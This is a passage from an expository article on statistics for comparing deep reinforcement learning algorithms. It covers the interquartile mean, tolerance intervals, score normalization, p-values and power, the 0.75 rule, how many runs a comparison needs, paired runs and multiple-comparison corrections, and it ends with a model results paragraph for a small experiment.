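The IQM ignores how bad the lowest quarter of the scores are. Patterson and colleagues object to using it on a single environment, because the lowest scores may be the most important result. In their experiments with the game Lunar Lander, some DQN agents flew off into space and collected huge penalties. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every attempt, and a few learned to jump off the cliff every time. These failures were rare, as in the PuddleWorld case, so trimming would remove them and make DQN look reliable.

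They accept the IQM for collections of environments, which they report is the use its proposers intended. Some Atari games, such as Pong, are nearly trivial for modern agents, and others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are nearly impossible without prior knowledge. Scores on such games can skew a summary without helping to distinguish between the algorithms.

This is a good reply for Atari, but it means the IQM leaves out entire games. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at which scores the IQM drops on Atari 100k. Almost all of the five runs on Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull were in the top quarter, and almost all of those on Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway were in the bottom quarter. Agents in their comparison averaged only 1.4% of the human score on Seaquest. An algorithm that raised this to 10% would make real progress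 on a hard game, but its IQM might not change.

They propose a different summary, Sym-HNS, which splits the 26 games into 13 on which earlier agents did well and 13 on which they did badly. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

Sym-HNS = 2 × (average on strong games) × (average on weak games) / (sum of the two averages).

DIAMOND had the highest overall mean, 1.46, but scored 21 times as high on the strong games as on the weak ones. Its averages for the two groups must therefore be about 2.8 and 0.13, which gives a Sym-HNS of only 0.25. The measure shows the weakness clearly, but the split depends on the four agents that Lim and colleagues used to sort the games and on their cutoff of 75% of the human score. It would be simpler to report the averages for both groups.

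They also point out that a profile whose axis extends to the highest scores squeezes the low scores into a narrow strip. A second plot of only the scores from 0 to 1 would solve this.

Pooling tasks does not fully answer the objection about failed runs either. *SUN* (2026) compares methods for exploring mazes and other environments. One variant of its own method came second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. The median uses each maze's average over all seeds, which the failed runs lowered. The IQM pools the runs first, so it could drop the failures individually. The paper treats this as an argument for the IQM, which shows typical performance without being driven by extremes. But the IQM alone would have hidden the collapses, which are a serious drawback for someone who can train only one agent.

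### Tolerance intervals

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals to show how much single runs vary. A tolerance interval is a range built to contain at least a stated share of all the runs a method could produce, such as 90%, with a stated confidence, such as 95%. As the number of runs grows, a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards a single point, while a tolerance interval settles on the range that contains the stated share of runs.

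The usual method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It starts from percentiles of the observed scores and widens the range to allow for the limited number of runs. The widest possible range is from the lowest observed score to the highest. The table shows the share of all possible runs that this range contains with 95% confidence.

| Runs | Share of all possible runs, at least |
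|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 46 | 90% |

Method A's five runs from the earlier example ranged from 62 to 93. We can be 95% confident only that this range contains at least about a third of the scores A could produce. A tolerance interval that covers 90% of runs with the same confidence needs 46 runs, unless the researcher assumes a particular distribution. Patterson and colleagues used 50 runs for their tolerance interval, which showed how DQN's results on Mountain Car varied during training.

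Even a correct 90% tolerance interval can leave out a failure that happens in 5% of runs. With three to ten runs, plotting every score is more informative.

### How normalization changes the result

Every summary that averages scores over tasks depends on the reference points used to normalize those scores. On the Atari game Asterix, random play scores 210, a human player scores 8,503 and the human record is 1,000,000. The algorithm MuZero scored 879,375. If random play is set to 0, MuZero's normalized score is 106 when the human player's score is set to 1, and 0.88 when the record is set to 1 instead.

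*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports results for three algorithms under several of these choices. In the last row of the table, any score above the record counts as 100%.

| Summary, in percent | PPO | MuZero | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, human player = 100% | 180 | 693 | 830 |
| Mean, human player = 100% | 892 | 3,054 | 3,381 |
| Mean, human record = 100% | 21 | 66 | 74 |
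| Mean, human record = 100%, capped | 21 | 34 | 38 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them vary. MuZero scores 3.8 times as high as PPO in the first row and 1.6 times as high in the last. Capping scores at the human record cuts MuZero's mean nearly in half. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) recommends the capped mean because it counts every game without letting a few dominate.

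Procgen researchers have often divided each method's score by PPO's score on the same game, because many of the methods build on PPO. Agarwal and colleagues found that this produces a few very large values that dominate the mean.

The scores in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) show how strong this effect can be. The paper's algorithm, IDAAC, scored 5.0 times as much as PPO on the game BigFish and 4.5 times as much on Plunder, but only 1.0 to 2.0 times as much on the other 14 games. Its average ratio to PPO's score over all 16 games is 1.76, compared with 1.50 for another algorithm, PPG. Without BigFish and Plunder, the averages are 1.34 and 1.31, so those two games account for about nine tenths of IDAAC's lead.

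These ratios are large because they divide by PPO's scores, which were only 3.7 on BigFish and 5.2 on Plunder. With scores this low, even a small gain in points produces a large ratio.

For Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend min–max normalization, which uses estimates of the lowest and highest possible scores on each game as the two reference points.

If BigFish scores could range from 1 to 40 and were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, IDAAC's 18.5 would become 0.45 and PPG's 11.2 would become 0.26. IDAAC's lead would be 0.19, instead of 2.0 on a scale with no upper limit.

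The choice of normalization can reverse a ranking. Suppose scores on two games can range from 0 to 100, and PPO scores 1 on the first game and 50 on the second. Method A scores 3 and 50, and method B scores 1 and 90. Dividing by PPO's scores gives A an average of 2.0 and B an average of 1.4. Min–max normalization gives A 0.27 and B 0.46. When scores are divided by PPO's, A's gain of 2 points counts for more than B's gain of 40 only because PPO scored so little on the first game.

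## P-values, yes/no verdicts and how many runs are enough

Researchers who compare two methods usually want to say whether the new one is better. They traditionally use a significance test, in which they calculate a p-value and call the difference significant if that value is below a threshold, nearly always 0.05. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning disagree about whether to use such tests. With or without them, most comparisons need far more than five runs of each method to establish whether the new one is better.

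### A p-value of 0.22

Method A won 19 of its 25 single-run comparisons with B, so its estimated probability of improvement is 0.76. The exact two-sided Mann–Whitney test, which counts equally lopsided results in favour of either method, gives p = 0.22. The difference is not significant by the usual convention, and some papers would conclude that A and B perform equally well.

The data do not support that conclusion. If the true probability of improvement is 0.76 and both methods' scores follow bell curves of the same width, their means are 1.0 standard deviation apart. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated this case in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. With five runs of each method, the Mann–Whitney test found a significant difference in only 20.5% of experiments.

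The interval of −6 to 22 points for the difference in means leads to the same conclusion. A true lead of 15.6 points fits the data as well as a lead of zero, because the estimate of 7.8 is halfway between them.

With three runs of each method, the Mann–Whitney test cannot give a significant result at the usual 0.05 level. There are 20 ways to split six scores into two groups of three. Even if every run of A beats every run of B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, because the opposite split is equally extreme. In the simulations by Colas and colleagues, the test's power with three runs was zero, even when the means were two standard deviations apart.

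| Runs of each method | Smallest possible p-value | Lowest estimated probability of improvement that gives p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | none |
| 3 | 0.10 | none |
| 4 | 0.029 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.77 |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.68 |

(The table assumes that no scores tie.) With five runs, A would have had to win 23 of the 25 comparisons.

### The case against significance verdicts

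Agarwal and colleagues advise researchers to avoid significance tests because they sort results into "significant" and "not significant", although p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are nearly the same evidence. They add that readers often take a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect and a significant one as important, although with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and the effect sizes compatible with the data.

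This advice follows a wider campaign among statisticians and other scientists. In 2019 *Nature* published "Scientists rise up against statistical significance" by Amrhein, Greenland and McShane. That year *The American Statistician* published "Moving to a world beyond 'p < 0.05'" by Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar, and "Abandon statistical significance" by McShane and four colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues cite all three, along with the economist David Romer's "In praise of confidence intervals" (2020). The critics mainly object to the significance threshold. Amrhein and colleagues did not ask for a ban on p-values, so a researcher could follow their advice and still report p = 0.22 for A and B.

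With three to ten runs, misreading non-significant results does much more harm than treating trivial differences as important because they are significant. If two methods' means differ by 0.05 standard deviations, the probability of improvement is 0.51, and a test would need more than 6,000 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trivial but significant differences are a problem for benchmarks with many thousands of test questions.

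Publishing only significant results from few runs also exaggerates the gains. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 standard deviations and a researcher compares five runs of each method with a t-test. The result is significant only if the observed gap is at least 1.46 observed standard deviations, so every experiment that passes the test overstates the improvement in these units by a factor of nearly three or more.

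### The case for tests

People who defend significance tests argue that judging results by eye is worse. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer plotted learning curves for two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah, all using the same implementation of DDPG. The 95% confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and one group looked as if it came from a clearly better algorithm.

Statistical tests did not prevent the mistake in this example. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, which excludes zero. But researchers can check a test's error rate. The team took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them and counted how often each test found a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time and the bootstrap about 10%.

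Their 2019 paper extended this check to six tests, using simulated scores and 192 real runs each of two algorithms, SAC and TD3. Welch's test was the most robust. Its false alarm rate was usually near 5%, but it could reach about 10% when one method's scores were skewed. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend Welch's test with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, although detecting a given difference at 0.01 takes about 50% more runs than at 0.05.

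They also warn against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs when comparing methods on one task. The warning does not cover summaries over many tasks, for which Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap.

Two of their other warnings are less convincing. One is against using the permutation test, which gave the earlier p-value of 52/252, with fewer than ten runs. But in their table the test detects differences with only two runs of each method. Four scores can be split into two pairs in six ways, so an exact permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/6. The false alarms probably come from their software, not from the test itself.

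They also counted many Mann–Whitney detections as false alarms when one method's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric, because the two methods had equal medians. But when the skewed scores stretch far above the median and not far below it, that method wins more than half of single-run comparisons. The test was detecting this real difference in how often each method wins, which is why detections became more frequent as the samples grew.

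The main benefit of thinking in terms of tests may be that researchers have to consider power before they start. The table gives the power of Welch's test at the 0.05 threshold in the simulations with bell-shaped scores. The column headings give the gap between the means, with the matching probability of improvement in brackets.

| Runs of each method | 0.5 standard deviations (64%) | 1 standard deviation (76%) | 2 standard deviations (92%) |
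|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | |
| 100 | 94% | | |

The blank cells would all be above 99%. With three runs and a gap of half a standard deviation, the test finds a difference no more often than it would if there were no difference.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 new methods with five runs each. Half are no better than the baseline, and half are better by one standard deviation. On average, 2.5 of the useless methods and 13.5 of the useful ones give p < 0.05, so 16% of the significant results are false. With 20 runs each, the share of false results falls to about 5%. If only ten of the 100 methods are better, more than 60% of the significant results from five runs are false.

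Patterson and colleagues cite statistical work from 2001 and 2017 to argue that, under sensible assumptions, a claim with a p-value of 0.05 may have as much as a 26% chance of being wrong, though this chance falls quickly as the p-value gets smaller. They explain how to run tests but suggest that an interval for the difference may be preferable because it also shows how large the difference is.

### Using an interval as a test

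One objection to replacing tests with intervals is that readers will check only whether the interval excludes zero, or 0.5 for the probability of improvement. That check is itself a significance test, because a 95% interval can be built from all the values that a test at the 5% level would not reject. Such an interval excludes 0.5 exactly when the test of 0.5 gives a p-value below 0.05.

Such a test also has the weaknesses of the interval it uses. *How Many Random Seeds?* compares two variants of DDPG, one that adds noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. With five runs each, Welch's test gave p = 0.1, but the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero. Anyone using that interval as a test would have reported an improvement, even though the more careful Welch's test was inconclusive.

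The improvement was probably real in this case. With ten runs each, the two means were 3,690 and 5,323, and the paper reports a Welch p-value of 0.0037, though its published means and standard deviations give about 0.011, which is still below 0.05. But a researcher who adds runs whenever a result just misses the threshold will get too many false alarms. Testing at five runs and again at ten, each time at the 5% level, gives a total false alarm rate of about 8%, and five such tests give about 14%. *AdaStop* (2023) proposes a test for comparing deep reinforcement learning agents that lets researchers add runs in stages while controlling the total false alarm rate.

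An interval contains more information than the yes/no verdict, which is the reply to the objection. Suppose four experiments give the following intervals for the probability of improvement.

| 95% interval | Verdict | What the data support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.55 | Significant | The new method wins slightly more often |
| 0.51 to 0.98 | Significant | It wins more often, but perhaps only slightly |
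| 0.48 to 0.52 | Not significant | Both methods win about equally often |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | Not significant | Almost nothing |

The yes/no verdict groups the experiments wrongly. The intervals 0.51 to 0.55 and 0.48 to 0.52 lead to nearly the same practical conclusion but get opposite verdicts. This is a good reason to report the interval even alongside a test.

Whether someone needs a yes/no verdict depends on what they have to decide. For someone who must choose between A and B today, at equal cost, and wants the higher average score, A is the better guess whatever the p-value. A researcher publishing a claim that others will build on needs stronger evidence, and fixing a rule in advance makes it harder to talk oneself into a result.

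### The 0.75 rule

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule that asks for more than significance. They calculate a 95% bootstrap interval for the probability of improvement and conclude that A is better than B if two conditions hold:

- The lower end of the interval is above 0.5, which makes the result "significant".
- The upper end is above 0.75, which makes it "meaningful".

They chose 0.75 because, on their five deep-learning tasks, it separated random variation well from the size of improvement that papers typically publish.

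They tested the rule on simulated scores based on these tasks, with 50 runs of each method. A false positive was a verdict for A when A was no better than B. A false negative was a failure to choose A when its true probability of improvement was above 0.75.

| Way of deciding | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing single runs | about 10% | about 75% |
| Comparing averages of 50 runs with a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
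| The 0.75 rule | about 5% | about 30% |

The figures for the 0.75 rule apply even when all 50 runs share one round of tuning. When each run had its own round of tuning, the rule came close to the best possible result.

The comparison with averages is not quite fair, because the fixed threshold was a lead of about two standard deviations, which corresponds to a probability of improvement of 0.92. With that threshold, comparing averages would miss most improvements between 0.75 and 0.92, however many runs were averaged. Bouthillier and colleagues themselves say that the threshold is the main problem, and that a t-test would adjust it to the variance and the number of runs. With 50 independent runs of each method, a t-test would detect a probability of improvement of 0.75 more than 99% of the time.

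The condition on the upper end is also much weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that the data do not rule out a value above 0.75. A wide interval meets it easily. The interval for A against B, from about 0.4 to 1, meets it even though that interval is compatible with B being the better method. To show that the probability is above 0.75, a researcher would need the lower end of the interval to be above 0.75.

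In small experiments, this condition never changes the verdict. If the lower end is above 0.5 and the interval is more than 0.25 wide, the upper end must be above 0.75. Intervals are usually that wide until there are about 40 runs of each method, or nearly 60 with the matched pairs in Bouthillier and colleagues' formula. With three to ten runs, and even with the 50 in their simulation, the rule is in practice an ordinary significance test. With hundreds of runs, the condition is useful because it stops researchers from presenting a reliable but tiny advantage as an important one.

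### How many runs one comparison needs

To plan an experiment, Bouthillier and colleagues use a formula that Gottfried Noether published in 1987 for the Mann–Whitney test:

N = (z_α + z_β)² / (6 × (γ − 0.5)²),

where N is the number of runs of each method and γ is the true probability of improvement that the researcher wants to detect. The values z_α and z_β depend on the error rates the researcher will accept for false positives and false negatives. With both rates at 5%, they are 1.645, so for γ = 0.75

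N = 3.29² / (6 × 0.25²) = 28.9,

or 29 runs of each method. This is a one-sided calculation, which looks only for an advantage of A over B. A two-sided test needs 35. Many researchers accept a 20% chance of missing a real difference, which reduces the two-sided number to 21.

| True probability of improvement | Runs of each method, one-sided test, 95% power | Runs of each method, two-sided test, 80% power |
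|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 722 | 524 |
| 0.60 | 181 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 46 | 33 |
| 0.75 | 29 | 21 |
| 0.80 | 21 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 9 |

Noether's formula assumes that the researcher compares every run of A with every run of B. If the researcher pairs runs at random instead, detecting 0.75 takes about 38 runs of each method rather than 29.

Detecting a difference in means with 80% power takes about 16/d² runs of each method, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of a single run. That gives 16 runs for a gap of one standard deviation and 64 for a gap of half a standard deviation. Colas and colleagues recommend more, about 20 and 100. Their comparison of SAC and TD3, with a gap of 0.93 standard deviations, needed between 10 and 15 runs.

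All of these calculations require an estimate of the standard deviation, and a small pilot experiment often gives a poor one. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, detecting a gap of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs. If the estimate from five pilot runs were 40% too low, a large but realistic error, the researcher would plan only seven runs. The paper recommends doing at least 20 pilot runs and then using more runs than the formula gives.

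### Paired runs

Pairing runs that share a condition, such as the data split, can substantially reduce the number of runs needed. The paired t-test then checks whether the average difference within pairs is zero.

Suppose the five runs of A and B had used five shared divisions of the data, with these results.

| Division | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 70 | 71 | 74 | 93 |
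| B | 60 | 64 | 66 | 69 | 72 |
| Difference | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 21 |

The average difference is still 7.8 points, but its standard error falls from 5.5 to 3.4. The p-value falls from 0.21 to about 0.08, and the 95% interval narrows to between −1.6 and 17.2. These results are valid only if the divisions, not the sizes of the scores, determined the pairs.

Pairing helps more when the correlation r between paired scores is higher, because the variance of the difference is proportional to 1 − r. Gains of one or two points are common in work on language models. In Li's experiment with versions of DPO, single runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. With that spread, each method needs roughly the following numbers of runs for 80% power.

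| Design | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 82 | 21 |
| Paired, r = 0.5 | 42 | 12 |
| Paired, r = 0.8 | 18 | 6 |

Pairing can widen the confidence interval when there are few runs, although Bouthillier and colleagues advise researchers to pair when in doubt because they think it does no harm. Five pairs give only five differences from which to estimate the spread, so the t multiplier is 2.78, compared with 2.31 for an unpaired comparison of the same ten runs. If the paired scores are unrelated, this makes the interval about 20% wider. Pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired scores is above roughly 0.58 with three pairs, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten.

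Sharing a seed often fails to produce such a correlation, for one reason that Patterson and colleagues explain. If a single seed controls the whole program and the two agents have networks of different sizes, the larger network uses more random numbers for its starting weights. The environment then begins at a different point in the random sequence for each agent, so the agents start in different positions. Giving the agent and the environment separate seeds solves this, because both agents then start in the same place and a hard start affects both.

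### Ranking algorithms over many environments

In two papers, Scott Jordan and colleagues call for much larger experiments because they ask a different question. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Jordan, Chandak and colleagues want to know which algorithms work well in many environments with little or no tuning. The usual practice of tuning once and then changing only the seed hides how hard the tuning was, so they draw new settings at random for every run. An algorithm that works only with careful tuning then gets many bad scores. They used 10,000 runs of each algorithm to plot the distribution of scores on Cart-Pole, a simple balancing problem.

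Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured how many runs are needed to rank algorithms reliably. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small environments about 334,000 times each and treated the results as the true values. They then drew 1,000 small experiments of each size and checked how often all eight confidence intervals contained the true values at once. The paper's text gives a minimum of 100 seeds for each algorithm in each environment, but a figure caption gives 10, 50 or 100, depending on how the environments are weighted.

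Even with 100 seeds, the intervals were on average 0.15 wide, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, when every environment had equal weight. Algorithms with similar scores would therefore be impossible to rank. Using more environments reduced the uncertainty, while comparing more algorithms usually made it harder to identify the best one.

These numbers are consistent with the figure of 29, which is for detecting one fairly large difference between two methods on one task. Jordan and colleagues require eight intervals to be right at the same time, and they use the mean, which rare failures can pull down. They also correct for 112 combinations of algorithm and environment, so each interval has a nominal level of about 99.96%. With 10,000 bootstrap redraws, each end of an interval then depends on only the two or three most extreme redraws, which probably makes the small-sample results less stable.

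On a larger benchmark such as Atari, 100 runs per game would take more than 20,000 GPU days for a single algorithm, or about 55 years on one GPU, based on the computing time given earlier. Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores should not be the only evidence for a new idea. They recommend adding controlled experiments on small problems that show why an algorithm works. Patterson and colleagues agree, and argue that knowing why an algorithm fails is more likely to carry over to new problems than a ranking.

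### Several comparisons at once

A paper that compares many methods needs a stricter significance threshold for each comparison. In Li's experiment, for example, the Bonferroni correction divided 0.05 by 19. With few runs, the corrected threshold can be impossible to reach. With five runs of each method, the smallest p-value the Mann–Whitney test can give is 2/252, or 0.0079. The Bonferroni threshold for seven comparisons is 0.0071, so a difference is not significant even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Comparing all pairs of eight algorithms takes 28 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0018. Reaching it requires at least seven runs of each algorithm.

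Holm's method is a better default than the Bonferroni correction because it gives the same protection and never detects fewer differences. It compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next smallest with 0.05/(n − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its threshold. The smallest p-value must still reach 0.05/n, so Holm's method does not help when no result can reach that threshold.

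Patterson and colleagues suggest making fewer comparisons. For example, a researcher who invents a new way to choose training examples from an agent's memory could add it to DQN and to another algorithm, A3C, and compare each with its original version. That takes only two tests, because the researcher's claim doesn't depend on whether the modified DQN beats the original A3C.

Testing at many points along a learning curve also needs a correction. Colas and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tests 100 points and declares a winner if more than 50 are significant. By their calculation, each test should use a threshold of 0.05 × 50/100 = 0.025. The researcher has to choose the criterion for declaring a winner before looking at the curves.

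Combining results from several datasets raises a similar difficulty. Janez Demšar recommended in 2006 using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats each dataset as one observation. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that this test has little power with only a few datasets. With five, it cannot reach significance at the 5% level, because even if the new method wins on all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625.

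### What papers report

Common practice is still far from these recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues trace the habit of using five runs or fewer to the benchmarks researchers adopted from DQN onwards, which need more computation. The 2021 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, includes a question about whether a paper reports error bars, but reporting them doesn't ensure enough runs. Jordan and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022. Of those with experiments, 91% compared performance and about 35% included experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works.

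Several of the 2026 papers described earlier still use three to five seeds. They are not a representative sample, but they show that such small experiments remain acceptable. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is partly because careful statistics usually lead to more modest claims, so researchers have little incentive to use them unless reviewers insist.

A small experiment can still be worth publishing if the paper is honest about its precision. For A and B, the results paragraph could read as follows:

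> We trained each method five times on one task, with a new seed for every run and the same settings throughout. We fixed the number of runs in advance. A scored 62, 70, 71, 74 and 93 (mean 74.0), and B scored 60, 64, 66, 69 and 72 (mean 66.2). A's mean was 7.8 points higher (95% Welch interval: −6 to 22). A won 19 of the 25 single-run comparisons, so its estimated probability of improvement over B is 0.76. The 95% bootstrap interval for that probability is about 0.4 to 1, which is probably too narrow with five runs, and an exact two-sided Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.22. The results favour A but are also compatible with a small advantage for B or a large one for A. Much of A's lead comes from the run that scored 93. If the true probability of improvement is 0.76, an experiment would need about 20 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting it.
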